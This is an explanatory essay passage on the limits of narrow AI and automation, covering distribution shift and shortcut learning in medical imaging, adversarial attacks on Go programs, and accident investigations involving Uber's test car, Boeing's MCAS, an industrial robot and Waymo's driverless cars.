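### Three kinds of shift

Most medical AI learns from examples that pair an input, such as an X-ray, with an outcome, such as whether the patient had pneumonia. A new hospital can differ in at least three ways from the one that supplied the examples.

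- *The inputs look different.* Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, gathered 15 public collections of mammograms from 12 countries. An American one consists of scanned film, and an Egyptian one of contrast-enhanced images. A program that had learned only from ordinary digital mammograms would find both unfamiliar.
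- *The outcome is more or less common.* Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.
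- *The same input goes with a different outcome.* One hospital might record COVID-19 whenever a laboratory test is positive, and another only when a radiologist sees signs of it on the X-ray. A clear X-ray from an infected patient is then a positive case at the first hospital and a negative case at the second.

Statisticians call these differences from the training data covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. Epic's sepsis model had a problem something like concept shift, because the patients with billing codes for sepsis were not always the ones the Michigan researchers counted as having it.

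A change in how common an illness is can be easy to overlook, because the program may work exactly as well as before. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 people:

| | 20% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
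| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |

The test gives the wrong result for 10% of patients at both hospitals. But a doctor who learned at the first hospital to act on every alarm would be wrong to do so about five times out of six at the second. Of the all-clears, 2.7% are wrong at the first hospital and 0.2% at the second. With Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, about 82% of the same test's alarms would be right, compared with about 8% with Indiana's.

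### A limit on how much worse a program can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a program can do in a new setting:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + best joint error

In symbols, for a program *h*, an old setting *S* and a new setting *T*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

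(The full theorem has one more term, which allows for estimating the distance from a limited sample.)

The distance depends on the family of rules from which training selected the program. Any two rules in that family disagree at some rate at the old hospital and at some rate at the new one. The distance term, ½ d, is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates at the two hospitals for the single rule that makes that sum smallest. If the hospitals define the illness differently, no rule can do well at both, and λ is large.

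To prove the bound, we first note that the program's error rate at the new hospital is at most the best joint rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of distance, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher at the new hospital than at the old one. At the old hospital, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

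In an invented example, if a program has an error rate of 5% at the old hospital, the distance is 10% and the best joint error is 4%, the program's error rate at the new hospital would be at most 19% and might be much lower.

The bound has no term for how narrow the task is, so a narrow task helps only if it keeps the other terms small, for instance because the product label lists the X-ray machines that a hospital may use. A hospital can use its own undiagnosed images to estimate the distance. But it usually can't estimate λ without some diagnosed cases, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out.

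For modern neural networks, the bound is often too loose to help. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When rules in the family can separate two settings that well, the distance term is close to 100%, so the bound allows any error rate. Researchers can use the theory to identify what matters, but they need experiments to measure how much accuracy a program loses.

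### Shortcuts

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The earlier finding that a network could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from helps to explain the drop.

Pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, so a network could predict it well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut because it predicts the outcome in the training data but has nothing to do with the illness.

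To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored better on its own test data but not in Indiana.

The combined network's score dropped the most in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but it was still the best network there. Networks trained at the NIH alone or at Mount Sinai alone lost little in Indiana but scored only 0.725 and 0.756. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so chance could explain that ranking, but the size of a drop is clearly a poor guide to which program a hospital should choose.

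A more extreme case came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 images of infected patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and more than 100,000 other images from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the illness perfectly. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of that performance on images from Spain.

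The researchers then looked for the image features the networks had used. Radiographers place a small letter on an X-ray to show which side is which, and the style of the letter differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between images, the predictions shifted towards the new letter's source. Moving the patient's collarbone to the top edge of the image also made the networks more likely to predict COVID-19.

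The researchers also considered other explanations. Simpler networks lost just as much accuracy. The two sources defined a case differently, as in the example of concept shift above, but the loss remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed visible signs.

Testing at another hospital is the usual protection against shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues found that it can miss some. If men are more likely to be infected at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will look accurate at both. Better data collection can help. According to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three curated by medical professionals did not.

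A related problem can arise even when nobody has made an obvious mistake with the data. Suppose developers train the same network twice from different random starting points, and both versions get 95% of the test cases right. One might rely on the lungs and the other partly on the letters. The test can't distinguish them, because both clues work on data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. The training data and the test don't determine which of many equally good models the developers will get, and those models may behave differently in use.

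Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compare two slightly different networks that outline lesions on breast ultrasound images, scoring each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On images from the training source, the first network scored 0.818 and the second 0.824, a smaller difference than two runs of the same network might produce. On images from another institution, the first scored 0.632 and the second 0.598, so the network that had seemed marginally better was clearly worse.

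### Whether broader training helps

The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies are old for this field. Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a huge, varied dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. If such systems transfer better to new hospitals, that might be an argument against narrow systems.

Kutlusan and Li made one of the most direct comparisons. They adapted DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million everyday images without labels, and compared it with two networks trained from scratch for each task. All three had the same medical training images.

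| Images | Two task-specific networks | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, same source as the training images | 0.818 and 0.824 | 0.803 |
| Breast ultrasound, second institution | 0.655 and 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Breast ultrasound, third institution | 0.632 and 0.598 | 0.705 |
| Colonoscopy, same source as some of the training images | 0.880 and 0.861 | 0.888 |
| Colonoscopy, a different collection | 0.632 and 0.618 | 0.698 |

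DINOv2 had no clear advantage on familiar data, but it did better on all eight outside collections. Those eight results are slightly less independent than they appear, because one collection duplicated images from another and two came from the same archive as the training images. Most of the scores also come from a single training run.

DINOv2 still lost a lot of accuracy on outside data, and it missed small lesions more often. In one collection of 380 colonoscopy images, each showing a polyp, it marked nothing in ten, which a doctor might find worse than a rough outline. One of the two task-specific networks marked nothing in a single image, and the other marked something in all 380.

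Other recent results also favour pretraining. *nnFoundation* (2026) is a set of models pretrained on three-dimensional scans, which its developers sent to partner institutions to test on their own data. The pretrained models beat models trained from scratch, especially where the partners had little data. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) used 816,183 chest X-rays to compare three kinds of pretraining on everyday images. At 512 by 512 pixels, the newest kind, DINOv3, did best on adults, and its advantage held at outside institutions, but it brought no significant benefit for children.

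A program can keep a good AUC at a new hospital and still raise many false alarms. The AUC measures only how well the program ranks patients, and the hospital must also choose the score that triggers an alarm. *NeuroPlast* describes a small network trained to recognise pneumonia on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its AUC was still 0.949 and it caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases. But it also flagged about 41% of healthy patients, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that several kinds of network also kept their sensitivity at new institutions but lost specificity.

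A hospital can often fix this by choosing a new alarm threshold, if it has enough diagnosed cases of its own. Some failures are harder to fix. In the same *NeuroPlast* tests, a skin cancer model detected 45.2% of melanomas in images from Vienna, where it was trained, and 18.6% in images from Barcelona.

The mammography study by Nguyen and colleagues gives more mixed evidence on breadth. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 15 unchanged pretrained networks, using data from one source. On two of three tasks, estimating breast density and predicting the radiologist's assessment category, the average AUC fell by 0.092 on outside data. For cancer detection it rose slightly, but definitions of cancer status differ so much between the collections that the average means little.

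| Network | What it had learned from | AUC for cancer on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Everyday images | 0.677 |
| DINOv3 with further training | The same, then one collection of mammograms | 0.626 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images of many kinds, with text | 0.659 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.718 |

Further training on one collection of mammograms made DINOv3 worse at detecting cancer in mammograms from elsewhere, which shows the risk of narrow data. But the best network, MaMA, was also built specifically for mammography. It was trained on mammograms paired with written descriptions, and it beat models trained on a much wider range of medical data. What a network learns from its data seems to matter at least as much as how broad the data are. None of these classifiers is a finished product, and an AUC of 0.718 would be poor for one.

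Pathology, the study of tissue samples, offers further reasons for caution. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models and found that all strongly encoded which medical centre a sample came from. Staining and other local practices leave visible traces, and classifiers built on the models tended to confuse different cancers from the same centre. Biological features outweighed these traces in only one model, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later test of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that even models that did well on average had some samples in which the traces of preparation and scanning dominated.

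More varied data can even make a model less accurate. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025), a study of heart recordings, found that combining several groups of patients in pretraining markedly reduced accuracy on new data. One possible reason is that a network can learn to tell the groups apart instead of learning about hearts, much as the pneumonia network learned about hospitals. A huge collection can also be unrepresentative. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a review, notes that medical foundation models learn mostly from data collected at academic hospitals in rich countries.

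Broad pretraining probably makes medical image models more robust, though it falls well short of making them reliable everywhere. This is an argument against narrow training data, but only indirectly against narrow systems, because a system with bounded abilities can still have broad training. The adapted DINOv2 was trained on millions of everyday images, yet it could only outline lesions and couldn't hold a conversation or plan anything.

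That combination may not always be possible. Image features learned from photographs carry over to ultrasound without giving a system any ability to act, but the broad knowledge that Aguirre thinks safe driving requires may be harder to separate from other abilities.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of how much a fixed task can guarantee. The board and rules never change, so a Go program never has to handle the kind of change that a new scanner or a different patient population brings to a medical imaging system. Developers can train a program against itself for as long as they like, and the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

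An opponent can deliberately steer a system toward inputs that differ from its training data. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries could only make legal moves, but could consult a copy of KataGo's neural network during training. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities before each move, the adversary won 72% of games.

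The adversaries lost to human amateurs at Go, but they had found positions that KataGo badly misjudged. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts could learn the adversaries' method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

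| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Search steps per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Add positions from known attacks to KataGo's training (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| The same defence, with more such positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds in which an adversary attacks and the program retrains | 81% | 512 |
| Replace the type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

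The defences did some good. Programs that retrained against a particular attack nearly always beat it afterwards, and retraining took little computation compared with finding the attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against the third program won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 steps per move. But another adversary won 42% of games against the same program even when the program searched 65,536 steps per move. Each time, Tseng and colleagues could find a new attack with less computation than it had taken to train the defended program.

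Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even an enormous number of practice games covers almost none of them. Programs that practise against themselves also tend to repeat the positions that their usual moves lead to. Every losing position was legal in Go, and so within the stated scope of the task, but training and testing had not covered it. Tseng and colleagues name a lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps, which fits the evidence from medicine.

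The win rates are not error rates for ordinary use. KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and patients don't try to fool the programs that read their X-rays. The Go results matter most for narrow systems with real opponents, such as programs that screen insurance claims for fraud or email for malicious software. For those systems, excellent average performance is weak evidence of how often a determined person can beat them.

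### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Since developers can't train a system on every input, they might instead have it notice unfamiliar ones and decline to answer. Ben-David and colleagues describe a way to check a whole batch. A hospital mixes its own images with images from the program's training set, and trains a second program to tell the two groups apart. If the second program can do no better than guess, the groups are similar in the ways that it can detect. If it makes very few mistakes, they differ. More precisely:

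distance = 2 × (1 − share of old images misclassified − share of new images misclassified)

If the best separating program gets 10% of each group wrong, the distance is 1.6, close to the maximum of 2. If it gets half of each group wrong, the distance is 0. Nobody has to diagnose a single patient to do this. (The bound uses a slightly stricter version of the same distance.)

The method's weakness is that it can flag differences that don't matter. A program that recognises hospitals from their X-rays more than 99.9% of the time would flag every new hospital, including those where the pneumonia detector worked well. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that even the mammography models that transferred best separated images by source.

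Checking inputs also catches only some kinds of change. Each X-ray on its own may look familiar even if pneumonia has become rarer, and patient records may look the same after a hospital changes its definition of sepsis. To notice either change, somebody has to compare the program's predictions with what happened to the patients.

A system can also judge each input separately and pass the doubtful ones to a person, which researchers call abstention. In the earlier invented example, 5% of inputs were outside the tested scope and the system got 3.4% of all inputs wrong. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of the inputs outside the scope and wrongly rejects 5% of those inside it.

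The system would then answer about 91% of all inputs, and its wrong answers would fall from 3.4% of inputs to 2.1%. Staff would have to handle the other 9%, and more than half of those would be ordinary cases that the system could have handled as well as any other. A more sensitive detector would catch more unfamiliar inputs but also send more ordinary ones to the staff, who might then start to ignore the detector.

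The detector has to identify unfamiliar inputs correctly, and a shortcut learned by the network can make it fail. An X-ray from a new hospital might carry the same style of letter as the COVID-19 images in the training set. The network could then give a confident wrong answer, and a check based on its confidence would not flag the image.

Abstention also requires somebody to be ready to take over. If a system abstains on a mammogram, a radiologist can read it later the same day, but the driver of an automated car may have only seconds to take over when the car meets conditions it wasn't designed for.

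## What happened with narrow automation in vehicles, aircraft and factories

In a car, an aircraft or a factory, a narrow program's output often moves a heavy machine directly, and harm can follow within a second. In a hospital, such a program usually produces a score or a mark for someone to read. Officials have investigated some of the resulting vehicle, aircraft and factory accidents unusually thoroughly, so these accidents are a good test of whether a limited function has limited effects when it controls something powerful.

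### Who decides where an automated car may drive

To deal with unfamiliar conditions, vehicle engineers list the familiar ones, which make up the operational design domain. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that a "Level 4" vehicle does all the driving within its domain and needs nobody at the wheel there.

The company that builds the vehicle sets its operating domain. American federal regulators don't approve the domain in advance, although they can investigate defects and require recalls. California, however, requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was limited in Northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose until the DMV enlarged its area on 21 November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The California Public Utilities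 Commission (CPUC) separately reviews how a company will protect its passengers, and it ruled on Waymo's safety plan for the enlarged area in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

Officials can also shrink the domain at short notice. Sierra Daily News reports that under rules California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. The state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter or stay in such a zone.

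A vehicle also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. Location is easy to check, because the car compares its position with a stored map and its route planner leaves out every road beyond the boundary. Weather is harder, because the car must determine from its sensors whether the rain has become too heavy. The hardest conditions to detect are those that require the car to interpret the scene ahead, such as a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

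A Level 4 car that detects it is outside its domain should bring itself to a safe stop, while a Level 3 car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. Neither response happens if the car fails to detect that it has left its domain.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel.

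The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. It was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, and a car at that speed can stop in roughly 30 metres of hard braking.

But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements and started predicting her path again. It did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

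Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms had been making its cars brake. One second of hard braking takes about 15 miles an hour off a car's speed. Uber had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

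The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and long, uneventful supervision makes this kind of inattention more likely. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

The first fault was in how Uber defined the system's scope. People cross streets away from crosswalks every day, so software that doesn't account for them isn't ready for a city street. Uber also removed protections that didn't depend on its software. It disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and, some months before the crash, stopped sending a second employee in each test car. It did little to check whether the remaining employee watched the road.

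### One sensor and the tail of an aircraft

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had a much narrower task than Uber's software. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by swivelling the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

MCAS was conventional software, with rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. Those few fixed rules made it more limited and more predictable than almost any AI system, so if a narrow task were enough to make a system safe, MCAS should have been safe.

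MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that could automatically push the nose down, relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS responded as if the nose were too high and pushed it down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to pull it up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

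MCAS had become much more powerful during its development, although its purpose had hardly changed. In the early design it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the wing angle and the g-force were high. Boeing then extended it to lower speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The tail could move a little less than 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could use up the whole range.

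MCAS's sensing failed first, but the failure became fatal because of what the system was permitted to do. Boeing was also at fault, because its hazard analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds, yet the manual that airlines gave their pilots didn't describe MCAS.

Boeing repaired MCAS without changing its purpose. In the version that American regulators approved in 2020, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

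### A packing robot and the usual fence

An industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. In November 2023 it grabbed a robotics company employee who was checking its sensor before a test run and crushed him against a conveyor belt.

Early news reports said the robot had mistaken the man for a box. Police then described it as a simple machine without advanced AI, and one official rejected the idea that it had made that mistake. Camera footage suggested the man had been carrying a box, which may have triggered the sensor. Most public information about the death comes from police statements made that week, so the cause remains uncertain.

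Whatever the sensor detected, the arm could move with full force while a person was within its reach. This points to a fault in what the arm was permitted to do, and probably in how the maintenance work was organised. Better recognition of people might have saved him, but factories have an older solution that doesn't depend on recognising people.

An ordinary industrial robot stands inside a fence. Opening the gate triggers an interlock, a switch that stops the arm through a circuit separate from the program that steers it. Before going inside, a technician locks the power off with a personal padlock. If the arm has to move during the work, it moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the technician holds down a switch.

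Deaths seem to be rare. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched American records of fatal workplace injuries from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Many of these people died during maintenance, when workers have a reason to be inside the fence. We can't tell from this count how many deaths the fences prevented, because nobody knows how many hours people spent near robots with and without fences. Still, a working interlock stops the arm even when the robot's program is completely wrong, a protection the safeguards in Tempe did not provide.

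Fences also keep people and robots from working together. Some newer robots therefore work without fences, at speeds and forces low enough that a collision shouldn't cause injury. A driverless taxi can use neither method because it has to travel fast among people.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo began by limiting where its cars could go. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. For years it kept driverless cars off freeways.

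Two comparisons with human drivers appeared in 2026. Waymo publishes one itself, and its September update covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote the other at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Both leave out freeway driving.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
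| Waymo crashes counted as causing injury | All those with a reported injury | Only those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police |
| Human crashes | Police reports, adjusted for unreported injuries and for where Waymo drives most | Police reports from the same urban areas, without adjustment |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
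| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the IIHS researchers read the account of each crash to decide which to count. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. Of 736 crashes across all driverless and test vehicles, they judged 22% serious enough for a driver to report. Counting crashes of every severity, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where there were few miles to compare.

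The injury results agree closely, but the human crash rates behind them differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS data. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their effect is large. A stricter test compares Waymo's own unfiltered rate in San Francisco, 0.67, with the unadjusted human rate of 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower, although the periods differ somewhat. The exact benefit is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to find a fair comparison that shows no benefit.

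Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of the 58 expected of human drivers. It doesn't yet publish a separate result for deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had half that number, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The second figure helps because newer cars have better safety features, which might otherwise explain part of Waymo's advantage.

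Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This also helps explain the low injury rates, but it can't explain the 68% difference in crashes of every severity.

Both studies compare Waymo with people driving on similar streets in the same cities, so easier roads probably aren't the main reason for its success. The limited service area did help Waymo learn one set of streets at a time, and researchers used it to choose which human crashes to compare. But a limited area doesn't guarantee safety. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, also ran a limited service in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that month.

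Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in new places. Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. To prepare, its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues had calculated human crash rates on freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025). A year later, Waymo still had too few freeway miles to publish a comparison.

### Closed lanes and stopped buses

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV, which had already imposed restrictions after earlier incidents, barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California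 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had now halted freeway rides in California twice that year.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November covering all of its driverless vehicles, 4,488 according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy when it filed. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer at first but apparently stopped when something blocked its view. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

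Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a third problem. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to make its cars stop for school buses flashing their red lights. Federal regulators are investigating whether the update worked, because most of the school bus violations occurred after Waymo had reported that the fix was in place. Investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

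These incidents are consistent with the crash statistics, which count collisions on surface streets, because most of the incidents caused no collision. They show that some limits on a single vehicle can be much stronger than others. We can compare such limits by supposing that the software has misjudged its situation and asking which limits would still constrain it.

| Limit | What enforces it | If the software misjudges the situation |
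|---|---|---|
| A factory robot can't strike people outside its cell | Fence and interlock | The fence still separates them, and opening the gate stops the arm |
| Waymo's cars stay off freeways | The map, the route planner and the permit | A car that can't recognise a traffic cone still stays off the freeway |
| Waymo's cars stay out of closed lanes | Mostly the car's own perception | The car may drive into the lane |
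| MCAS pushes the nose down only when it is too high (original version) | One sensor | The nose goes down anyway |
| Uber's test car meets only the road users its software expects | Nothing | The car may hit someone |

A mapping error could defeat a freeway ban, since the ban isn't a physical barrier like a fence. But it doesn't require the car to interpret the scene, and regulators can check compliance from trip records. The ban is also broad, because the DMV had no simple way to exclude only the construction zones on freeways and so excluded freeways entirely.

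When a system's limits depend on what it perceives, the best available protection is often a second system that could fail in a different way. Volvo's emergency braking would have provided this in Tempe, and the second angle-of-attack sensor provides it on the repaired 737 MAX. These backups protect people only if designers leave them on and let them stop or override the main system.

### Learned controllers in industry

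Most factory and chemical-plant control still uses fixed rules, but some companies have given machine learning direct control. In 2018 Google and DeepMind described a neural network running the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and calculated which settings would save the most energy. A local control system then checked those settings against limits chosen by the operators, who could return to ordinary control at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30% on average. It also said it had kept the AI within a narrower range than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability.

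The Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported in 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Both examples suggest that a learned controller can do useful work inside limits that other equipment enforces. However, the evidence comes from the companies involved, and neither published a fault rate that outsiders could compare with that of ordinary control.

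Inspection programs usually have fewer permissions. A program that looks for scratches in photographs of parts can let a bad part through or reject a good one, and the harm depends on what the part is used for, such as a toy or a brake. Its main weakness is a familiar one, that it can make more errors when its inputs change. In 2025 the German company MVTec released a harder set of test images, some with different lighting. The best methods had scored above 90% at outlining defects in its older set but averaged less than 60% on the new one. Newer methods may do better.

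### Missing miles and hours

Waymo's record is easy to discuss partly because Waymo publishes its mileage. Other companies don't have to publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have, which works without mileage data but gives no crash rates.

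The IIHS researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records, which described only 977 separate incidents. Nearly all the written accounts had passages blacked out, and some were missing entirely.

Combining public sources can introduce further errors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper acknowledges that the incidents include some from outside California. The mileage also looks far too low. Its highest monthly total is 1.05 million miles, in data that run to November 2024. Waymo alone drove 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles that year, according to its own figures, or about 1.5 million a month.

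Factories publish even less. Employers in many countries must report deaths and serious injuries, but they seldom have to report how many hours a robot worked, whether its software used machine learning, or how often an interlock prevented an accident. If a learned controller wastes material or wears out a pump, the failure may never appear in a public record, because the company can treat the loss as an ordinary production cost.

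## Whether people catch a narrow system's errors

Most arguments for narrow tools assume that a person will check the output. Relins and Birks explain why checking should work better for a narrow tool than for a general-purpose model. The person only has to check whether the tool's score or label makes sense given facts the tool doesn't have, not how the tool reached it. Suppose the missing-person tool labels a teenager low-risk, but his mother has just told the officer that he left a note. The officer can overrule the label without knowing how the tool works.

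A general-purpose model that writes a full assessment of the same case does the officer's job. To find a mistake in the assessment, the officer has to already know the right analysis or work it out from scratch, and so gains little from using the model. An officer who skips this check can't vouch for the result. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the promised time savings and a meaningful review.

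Checking a page drafted by a narrow system is often quicker than writing it. An officer can confirm in seconds that a quoted sentence appears in a witness statement. Omissions are harder to catch, since an officer who doesn't know about a note won't notice that the page leaves it out.

The argument also fits some narrow tools better than others. A radiologist who uses a mammography program looks at the same images as the program and may know little else about the woman. The radiologist's review then helps only if the two make different mistakes.

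### When both miss the same cancers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%, and that a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cancers go undetected. If the radiologist misses 80% of the cancers that the program misses, 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% go undetected. The program alone would have missed 10%, so the radiologist adds little in the second case.

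Testing the program and the radiologist separately could not show how often both miss the same cancer. If the program misses 100 of 1,000 cancers and the radiologist misses 200, they might both miss the same 20 or the same 80. Their separate error rates would be 10% and 20% either way, but 2% of cancers would go undetected in the first case and 8% in the second.

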